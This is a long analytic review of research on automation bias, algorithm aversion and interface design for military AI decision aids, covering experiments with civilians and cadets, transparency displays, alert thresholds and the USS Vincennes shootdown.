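
### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define automation bias as relying on an aid more than its reliability justifies. Following wrong advice is an error of commission, and missing a problem because the system gave no alert is an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, rejecting algorithmic advice when following it would have been better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who named this tendency, found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it performs better than they do.

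Experimenters usually measure over-reliance by counting errors, but an operator can make errors even when she relies on an aid appropriately. Suppose the aid is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the operator, on her own, is right in 80. If she cannot tell which cases the aid gets wrong, her best policy is to follow it every time. She will then make five errors of commission in 100 cases, but these are not evidence of bias. An operator who makes no errors of commission may be ignoring the aid and making 20 errors of his own.

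Full reliance on automation is sometimes correct. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 catapult launches from aircraft carriers. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The Navy can give that instruction because launches repeat under conditions that engineers can measure, but a target classifier in a new war has no record of repeated use under such conditions.

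A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If the same holds in a headquarters, users of more accurate software will catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes, which will offset part of the gain in accuracy.

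### Nine countries, one identification task

Most experiments on automation bias have used small samples, often of pilots, and few have used a military task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in 2022, recruiting 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

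Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and judged from features such as the wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. In most of these ten rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested or still in testing. Each recommendation was right or wrong at random.

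Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn focused on how this varied with people's background in AI, which they scored from a short quiz, experience with programming and AI products, and exposure to the subject in the news or at work. For advice from an AI, their statistical model predicts that people with the least background would switch 20 per cent of the time. The predicted rate rises to 25 per cent as background grows, then falls to 16 per cent at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

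Confidence also affected how often people switched after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with about 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Participants with above-average trust in AI were noticeably more willing to follow an algorithm if the researchers had described it as well tested, but the description made little difference to people with less trust.

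These results reflect willingness to switch more than bias, because the main measure counts switches to a correct recommendation, which are good decisions, together with switches to a wrong one. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5. However, among people with low practice scores, the proportion of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased, which supports the idea that knowledge helps.

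Few participants fall on the downward part of the curve. Three quarters had a background score below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the fitted model's coefficients put the peak near 0.42. In the model, then, more background went with more switching for most of the sample. The model's squared term also lets the curve bend only once, so it could not have shown a more complicated pattern. The raw averages peak earlier, near the middle of the sample, but the claim that experts become well calibrated still depends on few people.

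### The West Point experiment

Horowitz and Kahn defended using civilians by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin then tested that assumption at the United States Military Academy at West Point. In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course invited 529 cadets to take part in return for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the 2022 sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

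The task was the same. The researchers measured bias using only the AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide. They counted switching to a wrong recommendation as automation bias and not switching to a correct one as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Year of survey | 2025 | 2022 |
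| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Stated trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Trials counted as automation bias | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Trials counted as algorithm aversion | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The adjusted predictions come from a regression that uses only the trials with wrong advice and controls for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice accuracy, age and sex. They are about twice as high as the raw figures because the raw figures also include trials with correct advice, where there was no wrong advice to follow. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

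Cadets and civilians reported almost the same level of trust, which is a good reason not to substitute a trust questionnaire for observing behaviour. The cadets were more likely than the civilians to say that AI has many beneficial uses, but far less likely to think it more accurate than people. They also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The civilians' two rates were nearly identical.

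Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. This conclusion goes further than the design supports, because calibrated trust has to match a system's real performance. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random in every condition, so the adviser described as "extensively tested" was right about half the time, no more often than the one described as still in testing. The cadets responded sensibly to the adviser's description but had no chance to learn whether it was true.

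### What could explain the difference

The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing. This gap in skill could explain the difference between the groups, because someone who can see that the tail is wrong has little reason to follow bad advice, whatever she thinks of AI. The difference remains when the regression includes practice accuracy, which is evidence against this explanation. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment is probably incomplete.

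The groups also differed in ways the regression could not separate. The cadets were students at one American institution whose course director asked them to take part. The civilians came from nine countries and answered a commercial pollster's survey, and some of them may not have tried very hard. The surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became familiar to many people in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft by its shape does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person is still at an early stage of learning about AI. The first point is sound for skill, but it does not rule out a change in how people respond to advice from something called an AI.

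The study suggests that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' results, though it says it cannot prove this. Its regression gives little support to the role of AI exposure, because background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Neither did trust in AI or practice accuracy. The only predictor with a clear effect was being at West Point. The cadets' average background score was 0.41, which the study places further along the earlier study's curve towards good calibration. On the fitted version of that curve, however, switching is most frequent at almost exactly 0.41. This comparison does not support the study's explanation, though it is only approximate because the two studies weighted the parts of the score differently.

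The statistical evidence for a difference is moderate. The cadets' rate is based on 20 errors. The simple comparison of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent treats every trial as independent, although each person contributed several. The regression corrects for this and still shows a difference, with a wider margin of error.

### Checking the aversion figures

The equal rates of algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The number of trials does not fit that description. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so the expected number of AI trials is

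236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524,

which is close to the 516 in the table. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560, against 1,592. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of these trials, or roughly 262 for the cadets. The totals therefore appear to include trials in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start.

That would change what "aversion" means. A cadet who correctly answered "friendly", saw the AI confirm it and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice, because she did not switch. If half of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice, they kept their first answer in 229 of those 258. If, for illustration, three quarters of their first answers were right, about 194 of the 258 trials needed no change. Only about 35 of the 229 would then be real rejections, out of 64 trials in which the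 advice could have helped, a rejection rate of roughly 55 per cent. The rate would be quite different with a different share of correct first answers, and that share need not be the same for cadets and civilians.

The figure of about 45 per cent therefore does not measure the share of good advice that people refuse, and a recount is needed before concluding that training reduces automation bias without reducing aversion. The automation-bias rates have the same problem, which probably makes the gap between civilians and cadets look smaller than it is. A person whose first answer is wrong cannot switch to a wrong answer, and if the civilians began with more wrong answers, excluding those trials would raise their rate more than the cadets'.

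Recounting the results cannot fix the experiment's other limits. It could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no opportunity to revise their answer. The time limit put some pressure on participants, but they looked at one picture at a time, had no other duties and finished the survey in about 12 minutes. An operator several hours into a watch, with dozens of tracks to follow and a radio to answer, may behave differently. The choice of easier rounds also matters, because in these participants could see enough to catch the AI's mistake, whereas an officer given a recommendation based on 40,000 images she has never seen usually cannot.

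### Labels that made no detectable difference

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. A stranger appeared, carrying a rifle or a camera in one setting and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

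Trainees were about as likely to make the correct decision with accurate labels, false labels or no labels, and the differences were not statistically significant. The object the stranger carried mattered far more. If the estimates for the sharper version of the rifle-and-camera clips come from a standard logit model, they imply that trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when he had a rifle and about 29 per cent of the time when he had a camera. Trainees evidently shot many people who were holding cameras, and correct labels did not measurably reduce this.

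Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations. They had told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, so the trainees may have ignored them altogether. People may also trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool when they can see the scene directly. Dobos and colleagues also describe the correct choices in these clips as obvious, which is hard to reconcile with so many mistakes over the camera. Whatever the cause, the warning did not produce calibrated trust here, since the trainees seem to have gained nothing from the correct labels.

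With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but it is still useful alongside the West Point results. In both cases, young officers in training could inspect the evidence themselves, and wrong advice had a limited influence on them. That is some reason to doubt that people automatically defer to AI, but it is much weaker evidence about a command platform, where the recommendation may be most of the information the officer has.

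### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment with far more experienced officers. Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, ran it in October 2023 with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the US armed forces draw many of their generals and admirals. Most participants were between 36 and 55 years old. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, and who regulated it. This method, a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature changes the rating.

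Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the system shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. The officers trusted systems more for intelligence collection than for strikes, and more under American or international regulation than under none. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering average trust to 0.47 at the highest number. It made no clear difference whether China or Russia also had the technology. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) had described the officers as doubtful about working with AI, but most of these averages are above 0.5, the neutral point of the scale.

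The officers' preferences are sensible, and they count against the idea that soldiers defer to machines without thinking. But they are only stated preferences. No officer had to accept or reject a recommendation, and one who reports little trust in autonomous strikes may still approve a proposal after reviewing dozens that morning. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. This definition combines the attitude and the behaviour that Lee and See separate, but his survey measured only the attitude. He applies the results to strategic decisions, but the scenario described a new army technology in use and did not mention advice to leaders. He notes that other researchers could add such scenarios, and that the survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

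Evidence on people who operate these systems professionally would be more directly useful. Lushenko cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers gave broadly similar reasons for their attitudes to AI, but that study also concerns opinion. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces, and mid- and late-career officers. Non-commissioned officers are particularly important because the people who use decision aids to identify aircraft are usually relatively junior.

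One officer in Lushenko's experiment wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" before trusting a strike system that had no accountable human. How strict that demand is depends on whether the manufacturer reports accuracy or precision. If there are 4,000 friendly tracks for each hostile one, a classifier can be 99.9 per cent accurate and still be wrong in four out of five of its "hostile" labels. If the officer meant that 95 per cent of those labels should be right, software that detects 95 per cent of hostile tracks could mislabel at most one friendly track in 80,000.

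## Interface design for radar operators and image analysts

Engineers can measure how many friendly tracks a classifier mislabels, but the operator usually sees only a symbol, a label and perhaps a number. Designers decide what else appears on the screen, when it appears, and how much work it takes to reject a label. Those choices affect which of the classifier's mistakes the operator can notice.

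### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is how far a display lets the user see what a system is doing, why, and how sure it is. In 2014 Chen and colleagues divided it into three levels in their Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. An "agent" here is software that takes in information and acts or makes recommendations. Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022), in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, summarise the levels as what the agent is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next. The third level also covers uncertainty: Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, lists the likelihood of error and the history of performance under it. For a radar track, the levels might look like this:

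- Level 1: the software is following track 4127 with radar and camera, and has classed it as a drone.
- Level 2: it chose that class because of the track's speed and the frequency shifts from its propellers.
- Level 3: it expects the object to reach the perimeter in 90 seconds, and about four in ten such labels at this site have been wrong.

The levels follow the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a scene, understands them and predicts what comes next. Chen and colleagues did not intend every interface to supply all three levels. An operator with very little time may do best with levels 1 and 3, without the account of the reasoning in level 2.

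Studies assign different information to the transparency levels, which makes their results hard to compare. Chan's level 3 display contained predictions but no uncertainty. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar scale whose highest level is an estimate of the software's confidence. A finding that "high transparency" helped could therefore refer to a display with predictions or to one with a confidence estimate.

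### Labels, scores and ranked alternatives

The simplest display shows one label, which is quick to read but looks the same whether the software found one good match or nearly chose something else. A score shows some of this uncertainty, and a ranked list also shows the other candidates.

*PAHD* (Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a classifier that lists its most probable answers for synthetic aperture radar images. This radar combines echoes collected along a flight path into a picture, and it works at night and in poor weather. The classifier learned to recognise ten types of ground vehicle from MSTAR, a public American dataset. Three of its results show how much a single label can leave out.

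| Vehicle in the image | Highest score | Next highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2S1 self-propelled gun | 2S1, 52.6% | ZSU-23-4, 33.5% |
| BTR-70 troop carrier | BMP-2, 46.4% | BTR-70, 39.2% |
| T-72 tank | BRDM-2, 26.6% | T-72, 25.4% |

The top label is wrong for the BTR-70 and the T-72, but the right vehicle is second both times, 7 points behind for the BTR-70 and 1 point behind for the T-72. The correct 2S1 label leads by 19 points. The list also gives an analyst something to check: a BMP-2 has tracks and a BTR-70 has wheels, so an ordinary photograph might distinguish them. However, three examples are too few to show that a narrow lead reliably indicates an error, and the list ranks only vehicles that the network has learned.

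A display can also show how often the software has been right. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied this in 2009 with a simulated combat identification aid for soldiers. These aids send a radio query from the rifle to a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. If no answer comes back, the aid shows "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Chan reports that Wang and colleagues found that disclosing the aid's reliability led to more appropriate trust and better performance. In 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson built reliability information into the aid's display, and Chan draws on their work in recommending graphics and short text.

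A reliability figure needs updating when the mix of friends and enemies changes, because a "hostile" label is less likely to be correct when nearly every track is friendly. A figure from the training area could therefore mislead a soldier on a road crowded with allied forces.

Operators usually take longer to use a display that gives them more information. In 2014 Helldin and colleagues gave fighter pilots three displays for classifying targets: one without automated support, one with a suggested class, and one that also showed the basis for the suggestion. Chan reports that performance improved with transparency, but that decisions took longer and workload rose. The third display contained much more information than the other two, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra data rather than from insight into the software.

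### Showing the evidence behind a label

Chan's own experiment is especially useful because Chan counted responses to right and wrong advice separately. The participants were 27 civilian staff of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group with little or no experience of identifying ships. After about 45 minutes of training, they classified vessels as friendly, neutral or suspect using a simulated aid that drew on the sensors of an uncrewed aircraft. The aid involved no machine learning. Chan fixed its recommendations in advance, and six of the 20 scored ones in each session were wrong.

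Every participant used three displays. The basic one had coloured indicators for the ship's appearance, speed and course, and electronic emissions. The second added text explaining the aid's reasoning, and the third added both that text and predictions.

| | Basic | With reasoning | With reasoning and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 83.9% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 14.2% (23 of 162) | 21.6% (35 of 162) | 15.4% (25 of 162) |
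| Wrong recommendations replaced with the right answer | 82.7% | 75.9% | 81.5% |
| Average time to accept a correct recommendation | 24.8 s | 24.0 s | 27.4 s |
| Average time to correct a wrong one | 25.6 s | 33.1 s | 33.0 s |
| Trust in the aid's analysis (1 to 7) | 4.76 | 4.98 | 5.22 |

Together these figures imply that overall accuracy rose from about 84 per cent with the basic display to 93 per cent with the fullest. The whole gain came from participants accepting good advice more often. They caught no more of the aid's errors, and they took about seven seconds longer to correct one when the display included reasoning.

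Chan also reports that participants became more sensitive to the aid's accuracy, using a standard measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of correct recommendations that people accept, F is the share of wrong ones that they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. The average d′ rose from 1.99 to 2.66, but the increase does not mean that people rejected more wrong recommendations. The measure rises whenever H goes up and F stays the same, which is roughly what happened here.

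The cause of the aid's errors probably explains much of this. Chan's simulated aid had no access to the ship's own radar or to the Automatic Identification System, through which vessels broadcast details such as their name and type. Participants could see both elsewhere on their screens. The aid's account of its reasoning was accurate but incomplete, and it would have looked equally sound whether the recommendation was right or wrong. A line listing the sources the aid had not used might have helped more, because it would have directed people to the information that could overturn the recommendation.

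Each participant saw only six wrong recommendations per display, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The rise from 23 to 35 accepted errors was not statistically significant. Chan also notes that earlier studies, many of them about planning routes for uncrewed vehicles, found that transparency improved decisions whether the advice was right or wrong. The result is therefore a reason for caution about one kind of error and one kind of explanation, but it does not show that explanations never help.

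Patton and colleagues found a smaller effect in a different naval task, which they tested online with 126 participants. Each participant steered a ship among six others, one of which was either hunting it by closing in or shadowing it by copying its movements. Participants had to identify both the ship and its behaviour, so a guess had a one in 12 chance of being right. In earlier studies, people without an aid had answered correctly about half the time. In this study, an algorithm compared the ships' movements with the two hostile patterns and highlighted the most likely suspect. Half of the participants also read an explanation of why that ship was highlighted. The highlighting made people faster and more accurate. The explanation had little effect on any measure, perhaps because reading it competed with watching the ships.

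*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, comes closer to real targeting work. It reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of an AI decision support system for military targeting. Participants were averse to the algorithm's recommendations, particularly when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanation features reduced this aversion and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, reproduces the abstract, and a reader's comment there describes the explanation as three items of source data.

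That is good evidence against assuming that soldiers will accept whatever a targeting system proposes, but weaker evidence that explanations improve their oversight. Reducing their aversion to recommendations improves decisions when the recommendations are sound and worsens them otherwise. Chan's participants also became more willing to accept advice but did not catch any more of the bad advice.

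### Explanation maps for radar images

A classifier's label is harder to explain when the user cannot easily read the image. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues point out in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that an untrained person can't tell different targets apart in synthetic aperture radar images. Researchers have tried to explain labels by marking the parts of the image that most influenced the classifier.

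One method is to hide part of the image and check whether the network still gives the right answer. Belloni and colleagues moved a black square, 11 pixels wide, across groups of MSTAR images in steps of five pixels. The vehicles were 6 to 10 metres long, so the square hid only part of one at a time. If accuracy dropped sharply when the square covered the turret, the network depended on the turret. In a separate test, they blacked out the whole vehicle, its radar shadow or the background. The vehicle mattered most, followed by the background and then the shadow.

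Wijeratne and colleagues used a graph neural network instead. It treats each pixel as a point connected to its eight neighbours, and each layer updates every point's values by combining them with its neighbours' values. After the network chooses a class, the software traces the most influential points back to the original image and colours them red. The red pixels lay mainly on the vehicle and its shadow when the classifier was right, but were scattered across the background in the examples of misclassified vehicles.

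It is not surprising that the two studies' findings on the value of shadows differ, since they examined different networks with different methods. A map shows how one network reached its answer, not what makes a T-72 recognisable in general, and an analyst who has learned to read one system's maps may have to relearn them after a software update.

Wijeratne and colleagues report an accuracy of 99.2 per cent, although one of their own tables gives an earlier method 99.3 per cent. They advise commanders not to depend solely on the classifier when it has misclassified an object, but a commander doesn't know when that has happened and would have to recognise the error from the map. How useful scattered red pixels are as a warning depends on how often they also appear with correct labels. Suppose they appear in 80 per cent of wrong results and 5 per cent of right ones. Of 1,000 images, the classifier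 would get eight wrong, and the pattern would appear in about six of those and about 50 of the others. About one in nine images with the pattern would therefore be misclassified, compared with fewer than one in 100 of all images. That would justify a closer look but not rejecting the label. The study gives examples of the pattern but no rates, so the real proportion could be much higher or lower.

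None of this work has yet shown that such maps help people catch mistakes. Wijeratne and colleagues built a learned classifier but did not test it with operators. Chan and Patton and colleagues tested people, but with a scripted aid and a purpose-built algorithm, and their explanations were written text instead of maps. Showing a benefit would require giving trained image analysts real classifier errors, with and without maps, and counting how many they caught.

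The maps already have a clearer use during development. By covering parts of their radar images, Raudberget and Sandberg discovered that their aircraft classifier had learned to use the background. An engineer can spend a day studying hundreds of maps and then retrain the network, whereas an analyst with a minute per image has to read one map correctly and can respond to a bad one only by distrusting the label.

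### Setting the alert threshold

Explanations help only with cases that reach the operator, and the alert threshold determines which ones do. If *p* is the chance that a threat is real, *C_f* the cost of a needless interruption and *C_m* the cost of missing a real threat, an alert is worth giving when

p > C_f ÷ (C_f + C_m).

If missing a threat is 99 times as harmful as interrupting the operator, the display should alert the operator whenever the chance of a threat is above 1 per cent. The threshold rises to 50 per cent for a minor airspace violation if missing it is only as harmful as an interruption.

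In *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) draw on trials of systems from several manufacturers to recommend alerts that combine severity with confidence. Severe and probable threats should stand out, while alerts of low severity or low confidence should stay unobtrusive. This protects the operator's attention, but applied literally it would also play down some alerts that deserve an immediate interruption, such as a 20 per cent chance that an armed drone is approaching a fuel depot. The display can sound the alert and still mark the identification as doubtful.

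Doroftei and colleagues also advise grouping alerts that arrive close together and limiting repeats from the same track. Otherwise, one drone that repeatedly drops in and out of radar coverage can fill the screen with alerts. But the software may then suppress a repeat that contains new information, such as the drone turning towards the base. A safer rule would let an alert through whenever the track's class changes, or its course or distance changes by more than a set amount.

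Too many false alarms can also make people give up on a system. *User acceptance of intelligent avionics* describes experiments in which researchers varied the detection accuracy and false-alarm level of an emulated target recognition aid. Both affected how users rated the aid's tactical value, and the results suggested a cut-off below which users saw little value in it. These are ratings rather than behaviour, but an operator who sees little value in an alert will presumably be slower to look at it.

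### The timing of advice and the effort of rejecting it

In the West Point experiment, the cadets gave their own answers before they saw the AI's recommendation, whereas Chan's participants saw the recommendation first, at the top of the panel. The order matters if an early label influences how someone reads the evidence. Chan cites research suggesting that people give more weight to evidence that supports an existing belief than to evidence against it.

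Suppose an operator and the software each label the same 100 tracks as friendly or hostile. The operator labels 80 correctly, the software labels 90 correctly, and their errors are independent. If the operator answers before seeing the software's label, they will disagree on 26 tracks, and she can examine those more closely. Both will be wrong on only two tracks, and she will have no warning there because their labels agree. If she sees the software's label first and always accepts it, all ten of its errors will get through.

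The saving depends on her errors being independent of the software's, but a blurred image may cause both to make the same error. She also has to judge all 100 tracks herself, including the easy ones the software could have handled, and she may then defend her first answer against good advice. Answering first therefore suits an analyst with several minutes per image better than an air-defence crew under attack.

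Designers can also influence decisions through the controls. Doroftei and colleagues favour one-step actions and keyboard shortcuts, and they want the system to automatically record why an operator dismissed an alert. These records are useful to investigators, but requiring a typed reason only for dismissals would make refusing harder than approving, as in the second command post. Designers can avoid this by asking for a one-keystroke reason in both cases, such as "seen on camera" or "matches flight plan".

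Requiring the same steps to accept or reject a recommendation is still not quite enough. Chan's participants selected one of three identities and pressed "submit" whether or not they agreed with the aid, but when the display included reasoning, they took about 33 seconds to correct a wrong recommendation and 24 to 27 seconds to accept a correct one. A countdown based on the average acceptance time would cut off many rejections. In four or five of the 162 cases on each display, participants rejected a wrong recommendation but chose another wrong identity. An "unresolved" button would let an operator stop a doubtful proposal without knowing the right answer.

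Doroftei and colleagues propose six indicators for evaluating interfaces, including the times an operator takes to acknowledge an alert, begin tracking and verify the target. These times matter because a drone may leave only tens of seconds for a response. Evaluators should also measure the share of wrong labels that operators accept, since a design can make operators faster by making them check less.

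### Stale, missing and unfamiliar data

A track symbol can remain on the map after the sensor has lost the object. If a drone flies at 25 metres per second and the last detection is eight seconds old, the drone may be 200 metres from its symbol. Doroftei and colleagues recommend symbols that fade with age, and a small timeline for each track that marks detections, losses and reacquisitions. Noticing the fading takes almost no extra attention because the operator sees it while looking at the position. Fading works less well for information that ages over months, such as an entry in a target database, where the display has to show a date.

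Missing data also needs its own mark. An empty field can look like a reassuring result, as when "no emissions detected" means only that the receiver was off. In Chan's display, green meant no threat, red meant a possible threat, and yellow meant that no information was available. People used to traffic lights could easily read yellow as a moderate threat. Grey hatching would be safer because it doesn't suggest a level of threat.

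The hardest thing to show is that an object may belong to none of the software's known classes. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) lists this possibility as one of four problems in combining identification data. The others are imprecise evidence, doubt about which object a piece of evidence belongs to, and conflict between sources. The paper's belief model can represent these kinds of doubt separately, whereas an ordinary set of probabilities would merge them.

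In this model, each source divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers, and it can leave part of the weight uncommitted. Suppose a radar classifier gives 0.6 to "hostile" and leaves 0.4 uncommitted, while a transponder check gives 0.7 to "friendly" and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. Multiplying the weights together gives

- hostile: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- friendly: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28
- undecided: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12
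- contradiction: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

The transferable belief model keeps the 0.42 assigned to the contradiction, whereas a conventional method would discard it and rescale the rest, leaving "friendly" with the highest value, 0.48. A large value for the contradiction can mean that one source is faulty, that the two sources describe different objects, or that the true answer is missing from the list, as with a neutral aircraft when the software considers only friends and enemies. A note that radar and transponder disagree, without the arithmetic, would be enough to make the operator look for a third source.

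A single classifier has no second source to check it against, so it needs a separate test that warns operators when an object does not closely resemble the training data. The display should not put this warning on the same scale as the confidence score, because an unfamiliar object can receive a high score. The designer also has to choose a threshold for the warning. If it appears on every tenth ordinary track, operators will soon learn to ignore it.

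### Redesigning one track display

In this invented example, an air-defence console serves a base beside a small airfield. Track 4127 appears as a red symbol with the words "HOSTILE DRONE". The operator can approve the engagement with a large button, but to reject it must open a menu and type a reason. The object is a light aircraft with a failed transponder. It is 6 kilometres from the perimeter and flying towards it at 40 metres per second, so it will arrive in 150 seconds.

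The redesigned display replaces the two words with a small card. The times below are rough guesses for a trained operator, and a trial would have to measure them.

| Element | What the operator sees | Attention cost | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and identity on separate lines | "Drone 0.58, light aircraft 0.35. Identity not established" | 2 s | Treating a guess about the type as proof of hostility |
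| Local record | "Drone labels at this site: 31 of 50 right" | 2 s | Relying on a success rate from somewhere else |
| Sources, with their ages | "Radar 1 s, camera 40 s. Not used: flight plans, airfield tower" | 4 s | Acting on an old picture, or missing a source that the software never consulted |
| Predicted path | A cone on the map and "perimeter in 150 s" | 1 s | Rushing when there is time to check |
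| Warning of an unfamiliar object | A hollow symbol, only when the track resembles no known type | None for most tracks, 3 s when it appears | Forcing a new object into a known class |
| Equal controls | "Accept", "reject" and "unresolved", each with a one-key reason | 2 s | Accepting because rejection takes more work |

The card takes about 11 seconds to read and answer, compared with perhaps three for the old display. When more than a minute remains, the console also shows the live camera picture for ten seconds before it reveals the label, so the operator can form her own view. The operator can open maps of influential pixels and the full track history with one keystroke, but they are hidden by default because neither is likely to help enough here to justify the time it would take.

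The camera shows only a speck. The operator reads the card, sees that the software has used no information from the airfield tower, and calls the tower. Thirty seconds later the controller tells her that one of his aircraft is returning with an electrical fault. She has used 51 of the 150 seconds. If the tower had known nothing about the aircraft, she would still have had 99 seconds for a radio call or a closer look.

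With 12 such tracks at once, the cards alone would take the operator 132 seconds and leave no time for the telephone. The console should therefore open the full card only for tracks that might lead to an engagement and show the rest as plain symbols, much as Doroftei and colleagues recommend keeping secondary detail off the main view until the operator needs it. This saves attention but gives the software's ranking more influence, since the operator will hardly look at a hostile drone ranked near the bottom. In quiet periods, the console could also open the card for a few low-ranked tracks chosen at random. Each card would take her 11 seconds and give her some chance of finding a threat the software had ranked too low.

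## Air-defence accidents and operator training

A good display helps only if operators look at it and know which parts to doubt. In 1988, an American crew shot down an Iranian airliner despite having accurate data. In 2003, American crews acting on false classifications shot down two friendly aircraft. Official investigators later examined what the equipment had shown and what the crews had believed.

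### USS Vincennes, 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar to computers, displays and missiles. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

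Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His report, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), rests on unusually good evidence because engineers could read second-by-second radar and computer data from the ship's tapes. The crew's accounts differ from the tapes on most of the points that mattered.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
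|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb, to 12,950 feet at missile launch | A descent, beginning about 15 nautical miles away |
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Speed | A gradual rise to about 385 knots | Acceleration, which the ship later reported as 445 knots |
| Route | Inside a corridor 20 nautical miles wide, about 3 from its centre | Away from the usual line and turning to attack |
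| Aircraft type | None, because Aegis could not determine it | F-14 |

Mode II is a military transponder mode, while both civil and military aircraft use Mode III. The Mode III code 6760 was therefore consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the track was one.

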